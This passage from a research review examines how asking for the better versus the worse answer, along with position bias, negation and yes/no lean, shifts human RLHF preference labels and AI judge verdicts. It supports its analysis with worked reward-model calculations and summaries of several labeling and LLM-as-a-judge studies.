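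Since these labelers usually named only the better answer, the "rejected" one may have little wrong with it. Some pairs in *AlpacaFarm* differed only in punctuation, and labelers were supposed to call one response slightly better. About 18% of all verdicts were slight preferences, but the project's experiments treated them the same as the rest.

Anthropic's red-teaming data have the opposite problem. Workers chose the more harmful of two replies, so the other became the preferred one by default, although nobody had said it was good. If both replies helped with a bank robbery, the less harmful one would still count as preferred.

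### What the frame would do to a reward model

The first of the new custody problems by Shafir and Cheek, in which 71% of people selected the enriched option and 57% rejected it, shows how much the frame could matter. Suppose labelers gave the same verdicts on two chatbot answers, with A as the enriched one. If a share *p* of the labels favors A, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best when the gap between the two scores is

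$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the reject frame, the 43% of labelers who name B as worse count as favoring A.

| Source of the labels | Labels favoring A | Score gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select frame | 71% | +0.90 | A |
| Reject frame | 43% | −0.28 | B |
| Even mix | 57% | +0.28 | A |

The even mix describes neither group of labelers. It predicts that 57% will select A, when 71% do, and that 43% will reject A, when 57% do. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the estimate of +0.28 more precise.

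A scores higher than B if more than a quarter of the labels come from the select frame, and lower if less than a quarter do. A developer who combined two datasets without checking their labeling instructions could therefore change the reward model's ranking by accident.

Reward models usually learn general patterns from many pairs with a few labels each, rather than from hundreds of labels on a single pair. If compatibility affected labelers, a reward model trained on selections of the better response would learn to let impressive strengths make up for flaws, while one trained on rejections of the worse response would learn to penalize flaws more heavily.

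Training the chatbot can then magnify the difference. Developers commonly reward high scores while penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior. If the penalty has strength β and training reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of producing A instead of B are multiplied by

$$e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

With β set to 0.2, select-frame labels would make the odds of A nearly 90 times as high, while reject-frame labels would cut them to about a quarter. The even mix would make them about four times as high. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the two frames would still push the chatbot in opposite directions.

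Accentuation would do less damage than a change in the order of the answers, which adjusting β cannot correct. If selecting doubled every score gap without changing which answer was ahead, the reward model would rank all answers in the same order. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a developer could correct for it by doubling β.

### Experiments in which wording changed the labels

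*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that when labelers describe facts, their answers imply more rule violations than when they judge violations directly. In one of four settings, people looked at photographs of dogs. One group said whether each dog was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking, without knowing why it mattered. The other group read an apartment building's rule against such dogs and said whether each dog broke it. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone in the first group reported any of the three features.

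For dogs and school meals, the answers of people describing facts counted as violations 15 to 20 percentage points more often than those of people judging violations directly. For clothing and online comments, the difference was less than 8 points. People describing facts also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, which suggests that the gap didn't arise only from stray answers adding up because one "yes" was enough for a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone.

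Models trained on factual descriptions were worse at predicting people's judgments than models trained on the judgments themselves, and they found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted.

Balagopalan and colleagues also asked some labelers whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it, and found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring because the two questions are opposites, like "better" and "worse". But the result comes from a subsample, and judging one item against a rule isn't the same as comparing two items.

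In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the question in a task closer to chatbot training. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to a destination, gaining and losing points on the way. They then compared pairs of short paths. One path might have earned more points so far while the other made better progress toward the destination, so the better path could depend on whether participants judged by points or by progress.

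A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third was asked which reflected better decision-making. The question about outcomes shifted answers slightly toward the path with more points, while the question about decision-making had no significant effect. An algorithm more often learned to play nearly perfectly from the answers to either question, provided it assumed that people had judged the paths by the standard they were asked about.

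Each question had only nine participants, so a few people's habits could have had a large influence. In a second version of the game, which included random teleportation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked another group which path they would prefer to start with, intending to make people consider where each path ended up. Instead, the only significant shift was toward judging the quality of the decisions. Small changes in wording can evidently matter, but their effects are hard to predict. All of these questions asked for the better path, so they changed the standard of comparison but not the frame.

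Other experiments changed something other than the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined harm ratings for three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences between driving videos changed after they watched other videos that made the self-driving car seem safe or unsafe. These results show that labels can be fragile, but not what would happen if the question asked for the worse answer.

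### The missing test

No published study appears to have randomly assigned labelers of chatbot answers or other model outputs to the select or reject frame. Developers may have run such tests privately. Until someone publishes one, the reward model example above is only an illustration based on a custody problem.

The closest published test may be in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022). People compared images an AI system made from intact prompts with images it made from the same prompts with the words scrambled. They estimated the chance that the system with intact prompts was better than the one with scrambled prompts, and the chance that the one with scrambled prompts was better than the one with intact prompts. Consistent estimates should total 100%.

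On average, people were about equally confident whichever order the question put the systems in. However, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky screened out people whose two estimates totaled more than 110%, reasoning that they probably misunderstood probability. This is sensible for ranking image generators, but it removes the people whose answers most resemble Shafir's results. Both questions used the word "better", so the test changed the order of the systems but not the frame.

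A proper test would also have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, with the same question and the same answers, and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. A researcher who asked for the better answer and then, three days later, for the worse one would therefore find many contradictions even if the wording had no effect.

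Agreement between labelers can't reveal a bias that they all share. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, partly because they discarded outlying verdicts, but all their labelers chose from the same "better than" options.

### Effects on later judgments

The frame may also affect what people prefer afterward. In *Choosing Versus Rejecting: The Effect of Decision Mode on Subsequent Preferential Choices*, Yoon and Venkatraman (2025) showed 72 students pairs of products in 48 categories, such as flash drives. Half the students chose which item to keep under consideration, and half rejected one. All then decided whether they would rather buy the remaining item or a new one from the same category.

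Students bought their earlier favorite 70% of the time if they had chosen it, but 64% of the time if they had rejected the other item. If the first decision had no lasting effect and students made no mistakes, the better of two randomly selected items should beat a third two thirds of the time. Choosing an item, but not rejecting its rival, therefore seems to have made it more appealing. A follow-up with 800 online workers found a difference in the same direction, but it was barely significant.

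In another experiment, 52 students compared items they had chosen with items left after they rejected the alternative. They preferred the chosen items 55% of the time. Mistakes could explain this result even if choosing and rejecting had no lasting effect. If students mistakenly rejected the better item in 15% of their rejections, some of the remaining items would be the worse of their pairs, and students would prefer the chosen items 55% of the time.

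But the same mistakes would put some good items among the rejected ones. Rejected items should then have won about 55% of comparisons with items that students had merely not chosen. They won 48%, so mistakes alone can't explain the results.

For labelers, this effect would matter mainly when the same answer appears in several comparisons, because an answer that someone selected early might then win too often later. The difference between 70% and 64% equals about 0.27 points of reward score, although the effect could be larger or smaller for chatbot answers than for flash drives.

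### Which pairs are most exposed

No direct test has established which comparisons are most sensitive to the frame, so this can only be inferred from experiments on other choices. The most sensitive are probably pairs in which one answer is long and informative but has one clear error, and the other is short and safe. Labelers have more reasons to select the long answer and also a better reason to reject it, as with the two answers about stale bread.

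Bai and colleagues give a real example of such a pair. Someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College in detail but says there are 270 electors, when there are 538. They consider the honest answer better, but their reward models scored the detailed one much higher.

The select frame didn't necessarily cause this. The reward models were trained on labels from both of Anthropic's questions, and researchers wrote the detailed answer, so it may have differed from anything in the training data. The workers weren't expected to check facts thoroughly, and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A labeler who doesn't notice an error can't give it more weight when asked to reject a reply, so the frame should matter most when the flaw is easy to see.

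The wording probably also matters when labelers compare a polite refusal with a useful answer that has one risky detail. They could focus on the usefulness when asked for the better answer and on the risk when asked for the worse one.

Changing the frame should also reverse close comparisons more easily than lopsided ones. In the custody example, it moved the score gap by 1.18 points. If it had the same effect on every enriched answer, an answer with 95% support in the select frame would still have 85% in the reject frame. An answer would lose its majority only if its support in the select frame was below about 76%.

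Clear rules should reduce the effect of the wording. The labelers in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* saw a reference answer and had to put correctness first, considering length and fluency only to break ties. If one response is right and the other wrong, labelers who follow this rule will reach the same verdict whether they are asked to select the better response or reject the worse one.

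Discarding weak preferences should help too, since it removes many close comparisons. Bai and colleagues dropped verdicts with the lowest preference strength, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where one answer was "much better". But such a filter relies on labelers' answers to a single question. If asking for the better answer makes a flawed but impressive answer seem much better, the filter will keep that verdict.

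## AI judges asked which of two answers is worse

Researchers have tested AI judges with both questions, which answer is better and which is worse, but apparently haven't done the same with human labelers. In the most direct test, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, found that three judges identified the correct answer more often when asked which answer was worse than when asked which was better.

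### Goal-Reversed Prompting

In Goal-Reversed Prompting, a judge picks the worse of two answers, and the other counts as preferred. Song and colleagues took the instructions for picking the better answer, replaced "better" with "worse" and swapped the verdict labels, so a judge that picks Assistant A's answer as worse writes "B>A". In the main version, the judge first writes its own answer to the user's question, compares both candidates with it and looks for mistakes. It then assesses helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and missing information.

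The 350 pairs came from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively better. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. The pairs covered knowledge (154), reasoning (98), math (56) and coding (42). Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Song and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the judge preferred the right answer both times.

The last four columns show the change in each subject, in percentage points.

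| Judge | Asked for better | Asked for worse | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% | +7.1 | +5.1 | −1.8 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% | −1.3 | +7.1 | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% | +3.2 | +4.1 | +16.1 | +7.1 |

Song and colleagues emphasize the gains in math and reasoning, but most of the math gain came from Claude. GPT-4o got slightly worse at math and improved most in knowledge.

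Overall accuracy also rose in two variations. On 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o gained 0.7 points, Gemini 6.0 and Claude 1.9. On the original pairs with a much shorter prompt, every judge gained between 4 and 5 points. Song and colleagues suggest that stronger judges benefit more, but only the main test supports this, since Gemini gained the most on Claude's pairs and GPT-4o the least.

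### How strong is the evidence?

An accuracy near 62% on 350 pairs has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the two questions had used different pairs, the difference in accuracy between them would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, and even Claude's 6-point gain could plausibly be chance. Both questions used the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many verdicts changed, and Song and colleagues don't report that number.

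GPT-4o gained about 16 correct pairs. (The exact number is unclear because the reported 66.23% doesn't correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 350.) It could have switched 16 pairs from wrong to right and changed nothing else, which would almost never happen by chance. It could also have switched 134 from wrong to right and 118 from right to wrong, in which case a net gain of 16 would be unremarkable. The overall accuracies fit either possibility, so we can infer little from them about how often a judge answers the two questions consistently.

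All nine overall comparisons favored the reject frame, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they aren't independent because they share the same judges and many of the same pairs. For Claude's baseline, Song and colleagues re-evaluated a result from earlier work under their stricter rule, but they don't say whether they ran Claude again or rescored its old verdicts. If they rescored them, something other than the question may have changed too.

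The strict scoring rule makes the gains harder to interpret. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in both orders for 60 of 100 pairs, picks the wrong one in both orders for 20, and changes its pick when the order changes for the other 20. Its strict accuracy is 60%, although 70% of its individual verdicts are right. Now suppose a new question makes the judge consistent on 12 of those last 20 pairs, with six right and six wrong. Strict accuracy rises to 66%, but still only 70% of the individual verdicts are right.

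That gain is as large as Claude's, but the judge is no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Song and colleagues report that judges tended to be more consistent across the two orders when asked for the worse answer. They acknowledge that this explains part of the improvement but haven't measured how much.

They offer two possible explanations for the rest but don't claim to have tested either. One is that ruling out an answer is easier, because a single clear mistake can be enough. This is plausible for math, although the main prompt already told judges to look for mistakes under both questions. The other is that AI models tend to be too positive, and asking for the worse answer counteracts this. But being too positive doesn't determine which of two answers a judge prefers.

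The experiment also wasn't designed to detect Shafir's effect. JudgeBench pairs differ in correctness, and Song and colleagues didn't classify the answers as enriched or impoverished. Higher accuracy in the reject frame shows the wording may matter, but it isn't evidence for compatibility.

The three judges date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a rerun on a model released in 2026. Current models are far better at the math and reasoning problems that the three judges often failed on. The gain could be smaller for a judge that already finds most of the mistakes, but this is a guess.

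### Do the answers reverse?

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured whether a model's answers to the two questions were consistent for each pair, which they call *negation invariance*. They asked ten language models which of two summaries had "better coherence" and which had "worse coherence", keeping the summaries in the same order for both questions. In a second task, they asked which of two documents was more relevant to a search query and which was less relevant.

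For a set of *n* items, let *B*(*i*, *j*) be the item the judge names as better when *i* comes first and *j* second, and let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the one it names as worse. The score is

$$s_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\big[W(i,j) \neq B(i,j)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the judge names different items and 0 if it names the same one. A consistent judge scores 100%, and a judge that answers at random scores about 50%.

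On summaries, scores ranged from 48.9% for Llama 3 8B to 84.9% for DeepSeek-V2, with an average of about 71%. On documents, they ranged from 39.4% for Phi-3-mini to 89.2% for DeepSeek-V2, with an average of about 78%. Even DeepSeek-V2 therefore selected the same item as both better and worse in about 15% of summary comparisons and 11% of document comparisons.

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't generally help. The average fell to about 64% on summaries and 73% on documents, and Llama 2 13B fell from 84.0% to 40.3% on summaries. The models are small or old by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a leading judge in 2026 would contradict itself.

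A judge can score high on negation invariance without having a stable preference. If it always names the first summary as better and the second as worse, it scores 100% regardless of their quality. Llama 2 13B may have done something like this. It scored 84.0%, but when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the summaries, its preference stayed the same in only 59.3% of pairs. A judge that names the first summary in answer to both questions scores zero, although its answers depend just as much on the order.

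Liu and colleagues also tested whether training could improve consistency. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose negation score was 63.8% on a different set of summaries. Training it on ordinary comparisons, including some with deliberately wrong labels, raised its agreement with people from 64.3% to 70.3% and made it much less sensitive to order, but its negation score fell slightly, to 61.0%. The negation score rose substantially, to 87.9%, only when they added comparisons with the negated question. Agreement with people stayed about the same, at 69.7%.

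In this experiment, learning to answer "which is better?" more reliably did not teach a model to pick the other answer when asked which was worse. This matters because developers mostly collect labels by asking which answer is better.

### Negatively worded principles

A question that asks for the better answer can also be worded negatively. "Choose the response that is least unreliable" is still in the select frame, though it describes the preferred response by its lack of a fault. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of wording in the principles that developers give AI judges to produce training labels.

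Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama 3 8B choose between pairs of responses from 1,800 conversations, following each of 185 principles in turn. They randomized the order of the responses and compared the model's choices with those in five datasets of human preferences. On average, the model's choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for positively worded principles as for negatively worded ones (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). The researchers describe this as "27% more likely", but the 27% is an increase in the odds, not the probability. If agreement were 55% with negative wording, an odds ratio of 1.27 would put it at about 61% with positive wording.

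The wording may not explain this difference, because the positive and negative principles also differed in content. Two of the researchers had sorted existing principles into the two groups. The principles with the lowest agreement with human choices included avoiding financial advice and being cautious about medical advice, at 51.3% each. Most conversations involve neither topic, so these principles often give the judge no reason to prefer one response. To separate the effect of wording from that of content, the experiment would have needed to test each principle in both wordings.

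One of the five datasets came from Anthropic's red-teaming task, so some of the human preferences used as the standard came from asking people which answer was worse.

The pattern reversed after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues used 58 of the principles to train another version of Llama 3 8B, then had a separate copy of Llama 3 8B compare the trained model's responses with the untrained model's. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. But all the training conversations came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably helped especially with principles about avoiding harm.

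### How position bias can imitate the human effect

A judge with no preference between two answers might still name the first one 60% of the time, whether it is asked which is better or which is worse. The first answer's selection and rejection rates would then add up to 120%, and the second's to 80%. If a researcher always put the enriched answer first, its total would look almost exactly like the 119% in Shafir's custody result.

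The direction of the bias in each frame matters. If the judge names the first answer in a share ½ + *b*ₛ of comparisons when selecting and ½ + *b*ᵣ when rejecting, the first answer's total is

$$1 + b_s + b_r$$

If a judge has a bias of 0.1 toward naming the first answer in both frames, it names that answer as better 60% of the time and as worse 60% of the time, for a total of 120%. But a judge might prefer whichever answer comes first, and so name it as better 60% of the time and as worse only 40% of the time. The two biases cancel and the total is 100%, even though the order affects both questions equally.

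*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far judges' choices between the two positions were from an even split. The table shows the total the favored position would receive if each judge had the same tendency to name it in the reject frame.

| Judge | Departure from an even split | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 100.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 100.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 107.6% |
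| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 108.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 125.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 138.4% |

Position bias would hardly affect the result for the best judges, but for the worst it would produce a larger excess than Shafir found in any of his eight problems.

However, a judge's bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 has only a modest bias in the table, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that it strongly favored the second position when comparing summaries. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on school reading texts and student essays. When its verdict depended on the order of the texts, it favored the first in 97% of cases for reading texts but only 3% for essays. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated political science studies, a model leaned toward the second statement in one study but had almost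 no overall lean in another.

Since the bias can change this much with the material and the question, researchers need to measure it separately when they ask which answer is better and when they ask which is worse.

The effect of order can also outweigh real differences in quality. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four models compared résumés that differed in relevant qualifications. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and the difference was largest for Nemotron-3-Ultra. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time.

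Song and colleagues used both orders of the answers, so a simple preference for one position can't explain their gains, but a change in the strength of that preference could.

### Disagreement without a change of question

Even a judge that is unaffected by the frame can change its verdict when someone repeats the question. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this by having GPT-4.1 judge the same two responses to each of 500 prompts several times. Yorke set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. In each run, GPT-4.1 judged the responses in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss.

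With the default instructions, which ask for reasoning before the verdict, 21.2% of outcomes differed between runs. Most of these changed to or from a tie, and only 2.0% of outcomes switched from one winner to the other. When GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict, 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed, depending on the other instructions. The verdict-only format was more repeatable partly because it produced many more ties.

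Changing the order of the two answers usually causes more disagreement than repeating the same request. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 493 repeated requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, but reversing the order changed nearly 9% of winners. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that reversing the order changed the winner much more often for four judges that had to name one. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested judgments of advertising in chatbot answers, found that how often the winner changed also varied widely with which quality was being judged.

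| Judge and material | What changed | Verdicts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model comparing political statements | Nothing | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | Nothing | 2.0–7.0% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | Nothing | 17.7–21.2% |
| Model comparing political statements | Order | 8.5–8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reading texts and essays | Order | 20% and 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, advertising | Order | 12–47% |
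| Four judges, summaries | Order | 24–53% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because some tests allowed ties and others didn't, but they give a rough idea of what to expect. If a researcher keeps the two answers in the same order and asks only for a verdict, the "better" and "worse" verdicts may conflict in a few percent of pairs even if the frame has no effect. If the order changes too, conflicts in a quarter of pairs would be unsurprising.

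Older judges were also unreliable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to compare each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. This figure includes order effects as well as random variation, because Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses.

Yorke's method for separating the effect of new instructions from this background variation would also work for measuring the effect of asking which answer is worse instead of which is better. Telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes compared with the default instructions. But repeating the default instructions changed 21.2%, and repeating the new ones changed 19.3%. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves an effect of 6.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the original figure.

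Song and colleagues didn't report reruns, but their main prompt also asked judges to reason first, and they set the temperature to zero. If about 21% of their 350 pairs would have changed on a rerun, and the changes were equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would have a standard error of about 8.6 pairs. GPT-4o's gain of about 16 pairs would then be 1.9 standard errors, Gemini's gain of 8 would be 0.9, and Claude's gain of 21 would be 2.4, so only Claude's gain would be clearly larger than the variation between runs. The 21% may be too high, since Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models and counted changes involving ties.

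AI judges' verdicts are least stable when the two answers are close in quality. Brocai and Becker found that when the order of two reading texts was reversed, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated very differently, but in only 66% of the pairs with the closest ratings. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People did no better, with inconsistency of about 33% on complex tasks.

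The pairs most likely to show a difference between asking which answer is better and asking which is worse are also the ones on which verdicts vary most even when the question stays the same. Researchers would therefore need to ask each question about these pairs several times, with the answers in both orders.

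## AI judges asked whether an answer is good or bad

An AI judge can also assess one answer at a time, for example for accuracy or toxicity. Asked whether an answer is toxic and whether it is non-toxic, the judge should reply yes to one question and no to the other. Judges sometimes give the same reply to both, and experiments on the models' internal activity have begun to show why.

### Opposite questions, same answer

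Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, gave 14 judges each item twice, once with a question and once with its opposite. The judges wrote a one-sentence reason before answering yes or no. One of the four tasks was to identify successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The last two columns show how often judges gave the same answer to both questions, with the averages for all 14 judges and for the four from OpenAI.

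| Task | Items | Question | Opposite question | All judges | OpenAI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance? | Did it avoid concrete guidance? | 25.5% | 9.8% |
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is it not truthful? | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is it non-toxic? | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is it grammatically incorrect? | 17.0% | 6.1% |

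Changing the question affected jailbreak detection more than any other task, though only slightly more when all 14 judges count equally. The wording may be partly responsible, since "avoid" isn't the exact opposite of "provide", and a response with a few half-useful hints arguably does neither.

Hwang and colleagues call the share of contradictory pairs *inconsistency*. They measure acquiescence as the judge's overall share of yes answers minus 50%. A judge that never contradicts itself gives exactly one yes per item, so its acquiescence is zero even if every text is toxic. If *p*ᵧ is the share of items that get two yeses and *p*ₙ the share that get two noes, then

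$$\text{inconsistency} = p_y + p_n, \qquad \text{acquiescence} = \frac{p_y - p_n}{2}$$

Average inconsistency ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Random answers would give 50%. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B gave inconsistent answers on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

The Llama models leaned toward yes by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and OpenAI's models leaned toward no by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Some Qwen models leaned toward yes and others toward no. These leans look small because the better judges answered most items consistently, but they account for much of the remaining contradictions. Combining the two measures suggests that GPT-5 answered no to both questions in about four fifths of its contradictions, while Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to both in about four fifths of its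 own.

GPT-5's reasons changed to fit its answers. In one jailbreak item, the goal was to plan a theft from a charity. When asked whether the response provided concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered no because the response was too vague. When asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, it again answered no, because the response described a specific tactic.

Random variation explains little of this. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times with identical prompts, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items. But they didn't test rewording without a negation. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did, with questions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Across 24 judges, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond the judges' ordinary variation. OpenAI's models contradicted themselves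 on 5.6% to 8.6% of Hwang's truthfulness items, so the negation may add little to the effect of rewording alone. The comparison is rough because *JudgeSense* tested no OpenAI models.

### How a lean produces contradictions

Suppose a judge reads 100 comments, half of them toxic, and is sure about 80. The other 20 are borderline, 10 toxic and 10 harmless. The table compares four ways of handling those 20.

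| What the judge does with borderline comments | Yes to "toxic?" | Yes to "non-toxic?" | Inconsistency | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies them correctly | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| Answers yes to either question | 60 | 60 | 20% | +10 points |
| Answers no to either question | 40 | 40 | 20% | −10 points |
| Overlooks the "non-" | 50 | 50 | 20% | 0 |

If an AI judge tends to answer yes, the wording of the question can change the result even when the judge's assessment of the comments stays the same. For example, a developer who asks whether each of 100 comments is toxic might count 60 toxic ones, while a developer who asks whether each is non-toxic might count only 40 toxic ones.

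A judge that overlooks the "non-" contradicts itself just as often but doesn't lean toward yes or no, because it answers yes to both questions for ten comments and no to both for another ten. Llama 3.2 1B's results look more like this, with the highest inconsistency of all the judges but an acquiescence of only 0.2 points. It may also have leaned toward yes on some tasks and no on others. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of models' answers to moral dilemmas, likewise treats overlooking a negation and acquiescence as separate failures.

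Compatibility could also make a judge answer yes to both "Is it good?" and "Is it bad?", but it would affect some answers much more than others. In the stale bread example, shifting the weights changed the enriched answer's value by 5.6 points but the plain answer's by only 1.6.

Acquiescence works more like a bonus for answering yes. Suppose a judge calls an answer good if its value *V* is above a standard *t*, and bad if it is below. A bonus of *c* points for yes then produces two yeses whenever

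$$t - c < V < t + c$$

Only the answer's overall value matters, so a plain answer and an enriched one of equal value are equally likely to get two yeses. A researcher could compare such answers to tell the two explanations apart. Hwang and colleagues didn't classify their items as plain or enriched, so their results can't rule out compatibility. But compatibility is unlikely to explain the results on the grammar task, because a sentence's grammar has few strengths and weaknesses to weigh against each other.

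*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for models asked whether an action is wise and whether it is unwise. The average of a model's standards under the two questions measures its threshold for the evidence, and half the difference between them measures its preference for one answer word. Some models mostly answered no to both questions.

Researchers disagree about whether models usually lean toward yes or no. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* concludes that in English they favor the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. But the paper compares how often a model answered no to "Do you disagree?" with how often it rejected the same claims under neutral wording. That is the wrong baseline, because answering no to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the claim.

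Applying Hwang's measure to the paper's English "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" questions gives a different result. Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two Llama models leaned toward yes by 10 to 15 points, while GPT-4o leaned toward no by about 1 point. The Llama models and GPT-4o each leaned in the same direction as in Hwang's experiment.

Examples in a prompt can also make a judge lean toward one verdict. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge that saw mostly "yes" examples accepted many more answers, which raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points although the answers hadn't changed. Showing it mostly "no" examples had little effect.

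### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all 14 of Hwang's judges with newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten more recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, asking whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. A model that answers yes to both questions might favor the word "yes", favor the first option, or tend to affirm what the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by reversing the order of the options and replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B.

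Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, strongly favoring "no." The word itself accounted for −0.70 and the order for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever label stood for it. A bias toward affirming and a bias against the word "yes" may have canceled out in the yes-or-no test. A judge that looks unbiased with "yes" and "no" could therefore become biased when a developer switches to other labels.

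These effects were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. More reasoning reduced some of the effects, but it didn't remove all of them. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify what they wrote. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions, so the models' positions were usually clear even without a yes-or-no answer.

Huang asked models for their own moral views on dilemmas. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, ran a test closer to ordinary judging, in which AI judges checked 144 short counseling dialogues against rules for the counselor's behavior. One version of a rule required the counselor to end with a summary, and another said the counselor must not end without one. These mean the same thing, so the verdict should not change. Han and Kim also compared rules that stated a condition with equivalent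 rules that stated an exception. The table shows how often six inexpensive judges changed their verdicts across both comparisons.

| Judge | Rules in English | Rules in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.1% | 15.6% |

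Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, especially for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that Han and Kim ran with reasoning, changed its verdict between the positive and negative versions in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English. But almost a tenth of its verdicts were missing, mostly because it ran out of space before answering. Another Claude model wrote all the rules and test dialogues, and nobody reviewed them before the experiment.

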